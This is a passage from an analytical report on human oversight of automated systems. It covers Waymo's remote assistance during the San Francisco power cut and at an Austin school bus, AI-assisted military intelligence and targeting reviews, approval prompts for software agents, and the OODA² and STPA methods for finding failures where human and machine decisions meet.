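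Warnings from before an accident are much less open to this objection. Eurocontrol had proposed its change to TCAS, and exercises had exposed the weakness of encrypted IFF, before anyone knew which aircraft would be lost. But investigators still look back from the accident and find the warning that came true. They seldom count the other warnings then on file that came to nothing, so the record can make it look easier than it was to know which problem to fix first.

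Recorders also capture actions better than beliefs. Four of the Tupolev's five flight crew discussed the approaching aircraft aloud, so the voice recording shows who noticed what and why the instructor chose to descend. The Tempe operator was alone, so investigators could see on video where she looked but had to infer what she expected the car to do. Military reports have further gaps because of secrecy. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and even the board often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

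Claims about what would have happened otherwise are even weaker. The British inquiry judged that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, based on how the software should have responded to a changing flight path. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody can test it.

Accidents are also a highly selected sample, because investigators rarely examine encounters in which the same mismatch did no harm. Before Überlingen, other crews may have followed a controller against TCAS and landed safely. Patriot operators may have hesitated over a doubtful symbol until it changed, in which case the aircraft would have returned safely and nobody would have opened an inquiry.

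It is hard to tell from crash reports alone how much a factor raised the risk, because they don't show how common that factor is on uneventful trips. Suppose investigators find a distracted operator in 9 out of 10 test-car crashes. If operators are distracted on only 1 in 10 uneventful trips, distraction is a very strong warning sign, but if they are distracted on 9 in 10 of those trips as well, it is almost no help in predicting which trips will end in a crash.

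Of the investigations described here, only the Defense Science Board's provides a rough denominator, the 41,000 coalition sorties, and that figure does not show how many aircraft a Patriot computer briefly misclassified without anyone firing. Uber could have produced a better denominator by sampling video from its in-car cameras, which also filmed operators on ordinary days, to find out how often they looked away from the road when nothing happened.

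## What records from systems in service show

Crash reports leave out routine operation, but the companies and armed forces that run autonomous systems also keep records of it. In 2025 and 2026, regulators, a US senator and journalists made some of these records public. The most detailed come from driverless taxi services, whose remote staff answer queries from the cars.

### How a driverless taxi gets an answer

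In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies that run autonomous vehicles. The published replies include those of Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and of Tesla, Zoox and Waymo. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 driverless cars in six US cities at the time. Waymo's reply describes the exchange between car and person roughly as follows:

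1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when its software could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars.
3. The agent reviews the situation and replies. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.
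4. The car's software compares the advice with its current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool.

The software keeps driving while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies. In those cases the agent has no influence on the car.

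Dark traffic lights are an exception. According to a Waymo (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, a car that asks for confirmation at a dead signal waits until a human agent answers. Traffic behind the car has to wait as well.

Companies give their remote staff different amounts of control. Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake. A few could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour when everything else has failed. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if remote staff don't answer, for example by pulling off the freeway.

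These documents give enough information to calculate a ratio of staff to vehicles only for Waymo. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Aurora and Tesla named the cities where their remote staff work but did not say how many people work there. Waymo's ratio is a poor measure of workload because some of the cars are parked at any given time and Waymo kept its actual staffing ratios confidential.

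A better measure is agent time per ride. With seventy agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 agent hours a week, and its cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. That leaves at most 106 seconds of agent time per ride, even with no idle time. If these figures are right, people cannot be secretly driving Waymo's cars, as some sceptics suspect of the industry. But the figures don't show how often a car requests help, which could be several times a ride or once in fifty rides. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

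These figures are from February 2026, and the mix of roads has since changed. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo said it had "temporarily restricted freeway operations" (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

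### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. The company's filing gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 PM | Some signals are dark, but the cars cross them without notable trouble |
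| About 3 PM | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number and answers slow down, leaving some cars waiting at intersections |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends the taxi service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, almost two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so staff had to retrieve a car in fewer than 64 cases. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

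The queue model is weak here because it assumes that machines get stuck independently. Having cars ask for help and wait had worked in smaller outages, when only a few needed an answer at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. The filing supports his view, since the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to and the company took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged.

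Even so, the published numbers do not fully explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account of the outage, reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If 70 agents were on duty, every crossing needed an answer and all 7,000 took place in the hour after 5 PM, each agent would have received a question every 36 seconds, or one every 3.6 minutes if the crossings were spread over the six hours before the suspension. Agents who normally answer within seconds should have been able to keep up.

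Perhaps only some agents held the right certificate, or fewer than 70 were working. Agents may have needed longer to judge a dark and crowded intersection, and stuck cars may have sent more than one request. The outage also hit cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), which could have slowed messages in both directions. Waymo's accounts don't mention network trouble or give the number of requests or agents on duty, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

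Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This is probably more practical than hiring enough agents for the next power cut and leaving them idle until then, but it also removes a human check from many crossings. Nobody outside the company can judge how much this reduces safety without knowing how often agents used to tell a car to stay put.

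Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance. Markey's office also wants federal rules, but much of its argument concerns signal delay. It found that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across companies, and it cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. In San Francisco, the wait for a person mattered far more than signal delay. A two-minute stop is 480 times as long as the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports as the median delay to its overseas staff, so a rule that covered only signal delay would not have helped the stalled cars.

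### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, the answer came quickly enough but was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

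A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed, and there was no crash.

This was an understanding mismatch, and the interaction failed at the agent's reply. The car had correctly stopped for the school bus, but its request for help led it to pass the bus illegally. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the car asked for help because other vehicles were passing the bus. If so, the software may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that the bus was not loading.

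Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for advice about what an object is. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It has less basis for rejecting an answer about what an object is, because it requests that answer when its own classification is uncertain.

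The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would not hide stop arms that had been out while several vehicles went by.

A different rule for combining the two judgements might have prevented the pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recognises 90% of active school buses and agents recognise 95%. If the car always follows the agent's answer, it passes 5% of the active buses referred to the agent. If it moves only when both the agent and the software classify the signals as off, it passes 10% × 5% = 0.5%, provided that their errors are independent. They probably aren't, because glare or a blocked view can cause both to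 err. The stricter rule would also leave more cars waiting behind parked buses. The extra delay seems justified near a school bus but not at thousands of dark traffic lights.

Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December 2025, when Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The January incident happened after that recall, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another pass in Austin on 25 March. Illegal passes therefore continued after the recall, but it is unknown whether they became less frequent, because nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. It is also unclear how many of the earlier passes involved a remote agent.

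Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, which suggests that human drivers on this road did poorly. But the records also don't show how many of the other vehicles stopped, because the cameras on the bus record those that fail to stop. If the school district also counted the vehicles that did stop, it could compare how often Waymo's cars and other traffic fail to stop.

### A false report about a ship's cargo

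Armed forces disclose much less about errors they catch in time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one source thought the incident had "almost started a war".

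The story relies on unnamed sources. As Keating notes, it does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The AI may have invented the cargo, misread a real document or repeated a false one that a person would also have believed. It is too early to call the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, as Keating does, because nobody has said what the analyst could have checked or whether they tried.

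Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. If she is right, the danger arises when the analyst's report reaches the commander, who reads a firm statement about a ship and cannot see how weak the evidence is, much like the Patriot crew who saw only a missile symbol.

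One such case cannot show that AI has made intelligence less reliable. That would require comparing the error rates of AI-assisted reports and reports written without AI, and neither rate is public.

### Whether reviewers can keep pace with AI-assisted targeting

A related dispute concerns people who approve targets found by software. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics often cite Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although its error rate was as high as 10%.

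An opinion article in The Cipher Brief raises the same concern about Ukraine's Avengers system, which analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Ukrainian officials reply that the system filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. People still validate targets, allocate munitions and manage escalation.

To judge whether the reviews are real, an outsider would need to know how many people do them, how long each review takes and how many targets the reviewers reject, as well as the weekly total. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, which would overwhelm a single reviewer, but twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have about 17 minutes for each. Many of the 12,000 may also never become targets, since munitions are scarce.

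More time would also not help a reviewer who checks a target against the same bad data. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the strike to data that was probably out of date, and writes that questions remain about the role of Maven, the command system that helped the military hit 1,000 targets that day. A reviewer with more time but the same data would probably have approved the strike too. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, which addresses outdated data more directly than slower approval would.

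Defenders of faster systems point out that waiting for approval can also cause deaths. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more military and civilian casualties than letting the interceptor fire under rules people set beforehand. The article favors keeping individual human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions.

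That division makes sense because an army can delay a planned strike to check it but cannot delay an incoming drone. Defensive systems are still not safe, however. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed they were defending themselves, and a faster system that misclassified the aircraft in the same way would have fired sooner.

### Software agents that ask for permission

AI agents that write code or operate a computer often ask the user before they run a command or delete a file. Developers can easily count how often users click "approve", but a high approval rate could mean either that users have stopped reading the prompts or that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

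Take an invented set of 1,000 requests, 20 of which the user ought to refuse:

| User | Requests approved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 98% | 20 of 20 |
| Refuses 20 requests at random | 98% | Fewer than 1 on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 20 |

The first two users have the same approval rate, though one catches every harmful request and the other catches almost none. The careful user's approval rate is only two percentage points below that of the user who approves everything, and a small change in the agent's quality could easily hide that difference.

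Response times give a little more information. Someone who approves a long script in half a second cannot have read it, but a one-minute delay doesn't show that they did. The most direct test is to insert requests that the user should refuse, with the real action disabled, and count how many they refuse. Companies would have to do this sparingly, or users would learn to look for planted requests instead of real ones.

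An approval rate also excludes users who have turned the prompts off. If the most trusting users turn them off first, the approval rate can fall while overall supervision gets weaker.

### What companies count and disclose

Crash reports would not include the stalled cars in San Francisco or the car that passed the bus in Austin, because neither incident involved a crash. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Even if that figure is correct, it does not measure either problem, because nobody was hurt.

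Service records can also show how teams recover. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a student, who reported minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. In San Francisco, more than 96% of the long stops ended without anyone fetching the car. But this figure combines cars that received a late answer with cars that were merely stuck in traffic, so it does not show how well the remote staff coped.

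The California commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. This definition excludes a car that blocks an intersection for 119 seconds. Waymo objects that it cannot always tell from its logs whether a car needed help, so the count may also include some ordinary waits.

Companies also choose when to publish. Waymo's first account of the outage, in December, gave the 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars at a hearing on 9 January, citing trade secrets. The company released the 1,593 figure three weeks later, in response to the commission's questions, and reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future.

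These records do not show that Waymo's remote assistance is worse than its competitors'. Markey's office could criticise Waymo's overseas signal delay because Waymo had disclosed it, whereas Aurora and Tesla gave no average delay. Waymo also had far more cars in San Francisco that could stall than a company with 20 cars there would have had. It submitted its remote assistance programme to an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined training and daily operations. In its summary of the audit, Waymo does not state how often agents give wrong answers.

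The company has less control over which incidents become public when someone else keeps the records. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses film vehicles that pass illegally, and the district reported the incidents itself. No outside observer monitors military analysts in this way. The cargo error became public only because people who knew about it talked to CNN, and similar errors that someone caught earlier may remain classified.

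## Mapping the points where human and machine decisions meet

Waymo learned how its cars and remote staff would cope with many questions at once only when the power failed in San Francisco. Finding such a weakness is much cheaper while a system exists only on paper, and OODA² diagrams are a tool for doing this. An engineer draws the person's decision loop beside the machine's, marks every point where one passes something to the other, and works out how each exchange could go wrong.

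### From a diagram to a procedure

The diagrams come from LaMonica, Drnec and Miller's *Employing MBSE to Assess and Evaluate Human Teaming in Military Aviation Command and Control* (2022). In model-based systems engineering (MBSE), engineers describe a system through linked diagrams instead of separate documents.

Michael Miller, a systems engineer at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, has worked on such models before and since. *Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2019) works towards a general scheme for specifying these teams. *Applying a Systems Modeling Language Extension to Human–AI Team Design* (Miller and Todd, 2026) extends a standard engineering notation to cover human and AI agents and their interactions.

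Larwood and colleagues, of the engineering firm Synoptix, considered the 2022 paper a strong foundation with two gaps. It demonstrated particular failures but gave engineers no general classification to reuse, and it was not part of a defined process for working out what a failure would lead to. Their own paper, from December 2025, tries to fill both gaps with a procedure that has five steps:

1. Draw an activity diagram, which is a flow chart with a separate lane for each party. Each box is an action, and the arrows show what leads to what.
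2. Find the interaction points, which are the arrows that cross from one lane to another. In an OODA² diagram, these arrows always end at an observe action, because the receiver has to take in a message before doing anything with it.
3. Go through a general list of failure modes for each of these arrows.
4. Rewrite the failures that could apply in terms of the actual system. "The output is unstable" might become "the recommended landing order keeps changing".
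5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects on the whole system.

The paper concentrates on the middle three steps. "Left shifting" in its title means moving testing and analysis towards the start of a project, which is on the left of a typical timeline.

### Whether people use the output as intended

For step 3, Larwood and colleagues offer two sets of questions, which they call lenses, and illustrate them with a machine that gives information to a person. The human intent lens has one question: does the person intend to use the machine's output as its designer meant? They sort the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse, but do not define these terms.

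*Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, 1997) defines four terms that are now established in research on automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for example by accepting a landing sequence without understanding it. Disuse is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Abuse happens when designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without enough regard for how it will affect the people who work with it. For example, an airport's managers might buy a scheduling system and then cut a controller's post, leaving one person to check the system's output and talk to every aircraft.

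Larwood and colleagues' examples of misuse and disuse match these definitions, but their question does not fit abuse, because they ask what the user intends, while in Parasuraman and Riley's sense designers or managers commit the abuse. An analyst who followed the question literally would find nothing wrong with the remaining controller and might never examine the decision to cut the post. Uber's removal of the second employee from its test cars is a similar case.

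The question also takes the designer's intention as the standard, which can be unsafe. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado used the missile symbol much as they had been trained to. An analyst could have recorded this as correct use and not investigated further.

### Six questions about the machine's output

The machine behaviour lens covers six properties of the output. The failures in this table are invented examples for an AI that recommends the order in which aircraft should land:

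| Property | What the analyst asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The AI gives acceptable orders 97% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in strong crosswinds |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a lasting pattern? | It keeps placing one small airline's aircraft last, because its training data included few of them |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | Two controllers load the same traffic picture and get different landing orders |
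| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change in the input? | The wind increases by one knot, and the AI reverses the order of four aircraft |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report how confident it is? | It treats a guess about an aircraft's fuel as a measurement and shows the resulting plan without a warning |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the design conditions and just beyond it? | It copes well with 20 arriving aircraft and gives useless orders for 22 |

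Larwood and colleagues write "acceptable" instead of "correct" because some systems, such as image generators, have no single right answer. They also recommend measuring accuracy separately for different conditions. The 97% in the table would result if strong crosswinds affected 5% of recommendations and the AI's accuracy were 60% on those and 99% on the rest (0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%). Someone who saw only the overall figure would greatly overestimate the AI's accuracy in strong crosswinds.

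Engineers also divide accuracy into precision and recall. Precision is the share of objects given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of objects that should have the label that actually received it. The Patriot batteries in Iraq identified all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, a recall of 100%, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, so their precision was nine in eleven, or about 82%.

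Bias and accuracy overlap, since a biased system also makes errors. Asking about them separately is useful because people can learn a pattern of errors and correct for it, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did. A pattern that nobody notices is more dangerous because it may affect the same aircraft every time.

Variability and stability are easy to confuse, but they need different tests. Engineers measure variability by feeding the system the same saved input many times, and stability by changing the input slightly each time. Language models can fail the variability test by design because they often choose their words partly at random. Systems with a memory can also fail it because they may count a repeated input, such as the same low-fuel report received twice, as new evidence and become overconfident.

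Failures of uncertainty can occur even when the system has all the relevant information, because its display may leave out the doubt, as the Patriot symbol did. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose an aircraft identification display that would avoid this. It uses a form of logic that separates belief, disbelief and ignorance, so evidence against an identification looks different from a shortage of evidence. It also shows each sensor's verdict. In one of their examples, the combined verdict is "enemy", but the pilot can see that the sensors conflict and can decide which to rely on or look for more information. Couch and Miller report no trial of the display with pilots.

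Larwood and colleagues discuss robustness using the example of Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. They say such programs work like a lookup table and cannot respond to a situation that is not in it. This is true of basic Q-learning, but versions that use a neural network produce an answer for any input. That may be worse for the operator, because a bad answer is harder to notice than a missing one.

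### A landing order that the controller cannot follow

Larwood and colleagues apply the method to a fictional airport where an AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The AI and the controller both assess the traffic and work out where to fit the aircraft in. The AI then displays its recommendation, and the controller accepts it or follows a different plan.

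The arrow they examine most closely runs from the AI's decide stage to the controller's observe stage, where the controller reads the recommendation. They list three specific failures:

- The recommended order changes frequently.
- The controller cannot make sense of it.
- Understanding it takes too much thought.

The first is a failure of stability. The other two are forms of a general failure, which Larwood and colleagues describe as output "not understandable in a timely manner". None of the six questions covers whether a person can understand the output, or how quickly. Larwood and colleagues evidently found this failure by thinking about the controller's job, which suggests the questions work better as prompts than as a complete checklist.

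A controller who cannot make sense of the AI's recommendation still has to choose between it and their own judgement, and has lost time trying to read it. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, which is disuse, or accept them without understanding them, which is misuse. An analyst has to plan for both errors, because the same fault in the display can lead to either.

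Looking back, Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes. The data may lie at the edge of the conditions that the AI was designed for, or small changes in the data may keep reordering the sequence. The full trace, with mitigations, looks like this:

| Part of the trace | What happens | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unusual data makes the recommendation worse | Warn the controller when conditions approach the design limits, or design for a wider range than expected |
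| Cause | Small changes in the data reorder the sequence | Require a clear advantage before the recommendation changes |
| Failure | The controller cannot make sense of the recommendation | Make the display easier to understand |
| Effect | The controller ignores later recommendations | Use training and workplace culture to match trust to the AI's real ability |
| Effect | The controller accepts recommendations blindly | The same training, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance |

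Requiring a clear advantage is a form of hysteresis, in which a system needs more evidence to change its output than to keep it. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green when some value is above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. If the light turned green only above 55% and red only below 45%, small fluctuations would no longer make it flicker.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help at the airport. Suppose the AI recalculates every 5 seconds and is choosing between two landing orders. One causes 0.2 minutes less delay than the other, but the AI's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, independent each time. The AI then picks the worse order in about a third of its calculations and changes its recommendation about five times a minute. If the controller needs 20 seconds to check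 an order, only about one recommendation in six stays on the screen that long. Instability can therefore also leave the controller too little time to understand a recommendation.

If the AI changes its recommendation only when the other order looks at least a minute better, the changes fall to about one every six minutes, but the controller may sometimes see a slightly worse order for longer. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, or the AI might keep an outdated order on the screen just after a pilot had called for help.

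The other mitigations are less certain to work. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have difficulty detecting when it is near its limits, and that checking whether those limits are right is an open research problem. Monitoring acceptance has the same weakness as counting how often users approve a software agent's requests. Checking whether the controller accepts fewer recommendations when their quality drops would be more useful.

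A design can also make a failure grow as it spreads. For example, if the landing order feeds a second program that assigns parking stands, each change to the order could move several aircraft to new stands. Larwood and colleagues compare tracing to eigenvalue analysis, a mathematical technique that engineers use to find which disturbances in a system grow and which die away. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's precision. An engineer can calculate exactly when the swings in the delay equation start to grow, but an OODA² diagram lacks the quantities needed for such a calculation, so the analyst has to judge whether a failure will grow.

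### The fuel emergency behind the example

A real incident inspired the example. On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 carrying 301 people from Cancun arrived near Manchester in strong winds and joined a queue of aircraft waiting to land. After holding for about 20 minutes, it diverted to Birmingham. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report, *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), mentions no AI or other decision aid in the controller's work.

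The crew had first asked for East Midlands, their planned alternative, where the runway pointed more directly into the wind. The controller there refused because an assistant had asked the wrong office what the airport could accept and was told it could take nothing larger than a Boeing 737-800. Five minutes after the refusal, the right office said a 787 could land. The controller tried to tell the crew a few minutes later but got no reply.

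At Birmingham, the crew broke off their first approach about 240 feet above the ground because of a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They had 2,700 kilograms of fuel left and declared an emergency. The radar controller told them to expect another 25 nautical miles before landing, then transferred them to a second controller at the next desk.

The second controller's colleague had told him about the emergency, but he still put another aircraft ahead of the 787 because it was already on his radio frequency when the 787 called. That aircraft flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline and had to turn back to it, which made the 787's route longer still. The 787 flew 53 nautical miles and landed with 1,250 kilograms of fuel, less than the 1,911 kilograms the flight plan had set aside as a final reserve. Birmingham's own investigation found that the controller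 had missed the chance to put the 787 first because his workload was high and the situation was complex.

The AAIB estimates that the extra distance used about 400 kilograms of fuel. Without it, the aircraft would have landed with about 1,650 kilograms, still below its reserve. Putting the 787 first would not have prevented a serious shortage, but it would have left more fuel for dealing with a further problem. On the same figures, another missed approach followed by a 25-mile circuit would have used about 1,050 kilograms, so the crew would have landed with about 200 kilograms, compared with 600 if they had not flown the extra distance.

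The fictional AI probably would not have helped. The controller already knew which aircraft had the emergency, but he lacked time. A recommendation he could understand at a glance might have saved him some, but one he had to study would have added to his workload. Birmingham's simpler remedy was to remind controllers to give an aircraft in an emergency an uninterrupted approach, rearranging other traffic if necessary.

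The AI might even have recommended the wrong order. Larwood and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the effect of delays on other flights. If that is its only objective, it could put an aircraft short of fuel second because this delays fewer flights. The recommendation would be stable, and accurate by the AI's own measure, but it would not match the controller's intent. An analyst would notice this goal mismatch only by defining an "acceptable" order by what the controller wants in an emergency.

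### A decision that never reaches the machine

The fictional AI could also have failed because nobody told it about the emergency. At Birmingham, one controller passed the news to another at an adjacent desk, so a scheduling program would not have received it.

One row in Larwood and colleagues' table covers an arrow in this direction, from the controller's decide stage to the AI's observe stage, but they leave the interaction's name and failures blank. The following entries are an invented way to complete it and do not come from their paper:

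| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The AI receives the landing order that the controller has chosen |
| General failure | The person's decision reaches the machine late or not at all |
| Specific failure | The controller puts the emergency aircraft first by radio but does not enter the new order |
| Possible causes | Entering it takes several steps, the controller is busy, and the colleagues who need to know already do |
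| Immediate effect | The AI keeps planning from the old order and recommends landing another aircraft first |
| Later effects | The controller ignores the AI for the rest of the shift, or a relief controller takes over and follows its recommendation |
| Mitigations | A single button that marks an aircraft as an emergency, and a display of the order that the AI currently assumes |

This is an understanding mismatch, and it is easy to overlook because the controller has done the urgent part of the job correctly. It also shows that the machine can be out of the loop, as Blaha warned.

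The two sets of questions are less helpful in this direction, because Larwood and colleagues wrote them about a machine's output. An analyst could still adapt some of them, asking whether the controller's entry matches what the controller told the pilots (accuracy), or whether the controller can enter a plan that is still uncertain. But the most important question here is whether the entry arrives in time.

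Mitigations can create new interaction points. Suppose the AI compares the aircraft's movements with the order it assumes and asks the controller about any difference. This could reveal the missing entry, but it would also interrupt a busy controller. The analyst should therefore add this interaction to the diagram as a new arrow and repeat the analysis for it.

### What the method leaves to the analyst

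The method requires only a description of who does what and who passes information to whom, so an engineer can use it very early, before there is working software or performance data. It also forces the analyst to look at every exchange, including routine ones such as a controller typing in a landing order.

The results depend heavily on what the first diagram includes. A diagram of the Birmingham controller and a scheduling AI would leave out the East Midlands office, although the misunderstanding there helped send the aircraft to Birmingham. Larwood and colleagues say the analysis should cover the system's whole operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for. Their example covers one activity at one airport, so it gives little idea of how much work a full analysis would take.

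The volume of results could also be a problem. The method asks one question about human intent and six about the machine for each arrow from machine to person, so a system with 12 such arrows needs 84 answers. The analyst then has to trace every failure in both directions. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for tracing, because they think it depends on the system, so two analysts could reasonably stop at different points and list different effects. The method also does not rank the failures, so a confusing icon can appear next to a missed emergency in the table. Larwood and colleagues do not intend it to replace established human factors and safety engineering methods, so a project team could use those to decide which failures to fix first.

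Time is a more serious omission. The two loops may run at very different speeds, but an arrow on the diagram does not show how long a message takes or when it becomes too old to use. Larwood and colleagues suggest a future lens on time-dependency. Until then, analysts could write estimated times beside the arrows, as in the example of the recommendation that changes every few seconds. For further questions, they could start with Couch and Miller's list of threats to human control, which puts inadequate time first and also includes too little expertise, poor situation awareness, badly matched trust and missing controls.

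Couch and Miller also argue that AI cannot speed up a single decision while a person is in the loop for it. This seems too strong, because software can save time by gathering and combining information before the person decides. Their own aircraft display works this way. The pilot is on the loop for the sensors and the recommendation, and in the loop for the final identification. But the whole decision still takes at least as long as the person's part, and a diagram without durations will not show whether it can be made soon enough.

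Larwood and colleagues do not report testing their method on a real system. Their example starts from a known incident and ends with plausible failures, so it shows how to use the method but not whether it finds problems that engineers would otherwise miss. There is better evidence on this point for Rushby's model checking, which found new mismatches in repaired autopilot designs.

Examining arrows one at a time can also hide a conflict between them. An analyst who checked the two orders to the Tupolev crew at Überlingen separately for accuracy, stability and the other properties could have approved both, since either would have worked alone. To find the danger, the analyst has to consider both orders reaching the cockpit within seconds of each other. The OODA² procedure has no step for this, whereas analysts using STPA examine whether a command is safe in the situation where it arrives.

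## Analysing unsafe combinations of commands with STPA

An engineer who uses STPA starts with the commands that people and machines give in a system and works out when each would be dangerous. In the standard handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a ferry service in Washington state where, one day, nobody could drive the rental cars off the ferries. The rental company had fitted anti-theft devices that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, including cars parked on a moving ferry. Every device had worked as intended, but the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

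In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas accept this method for simpler electromechanical systems, but argue that it misses accidents in which every component meets its specification. They treat safety as a control problem. The designers state the limits the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and the analyst checks whether the people, software and rules in charge can keep it within them. Component failure is still one of several ways to lose control.

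### The four steps

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a system in which one operator supervises several drones. Software called the fleet controller draws up a plan for the drones, and the operator approves or denies it.

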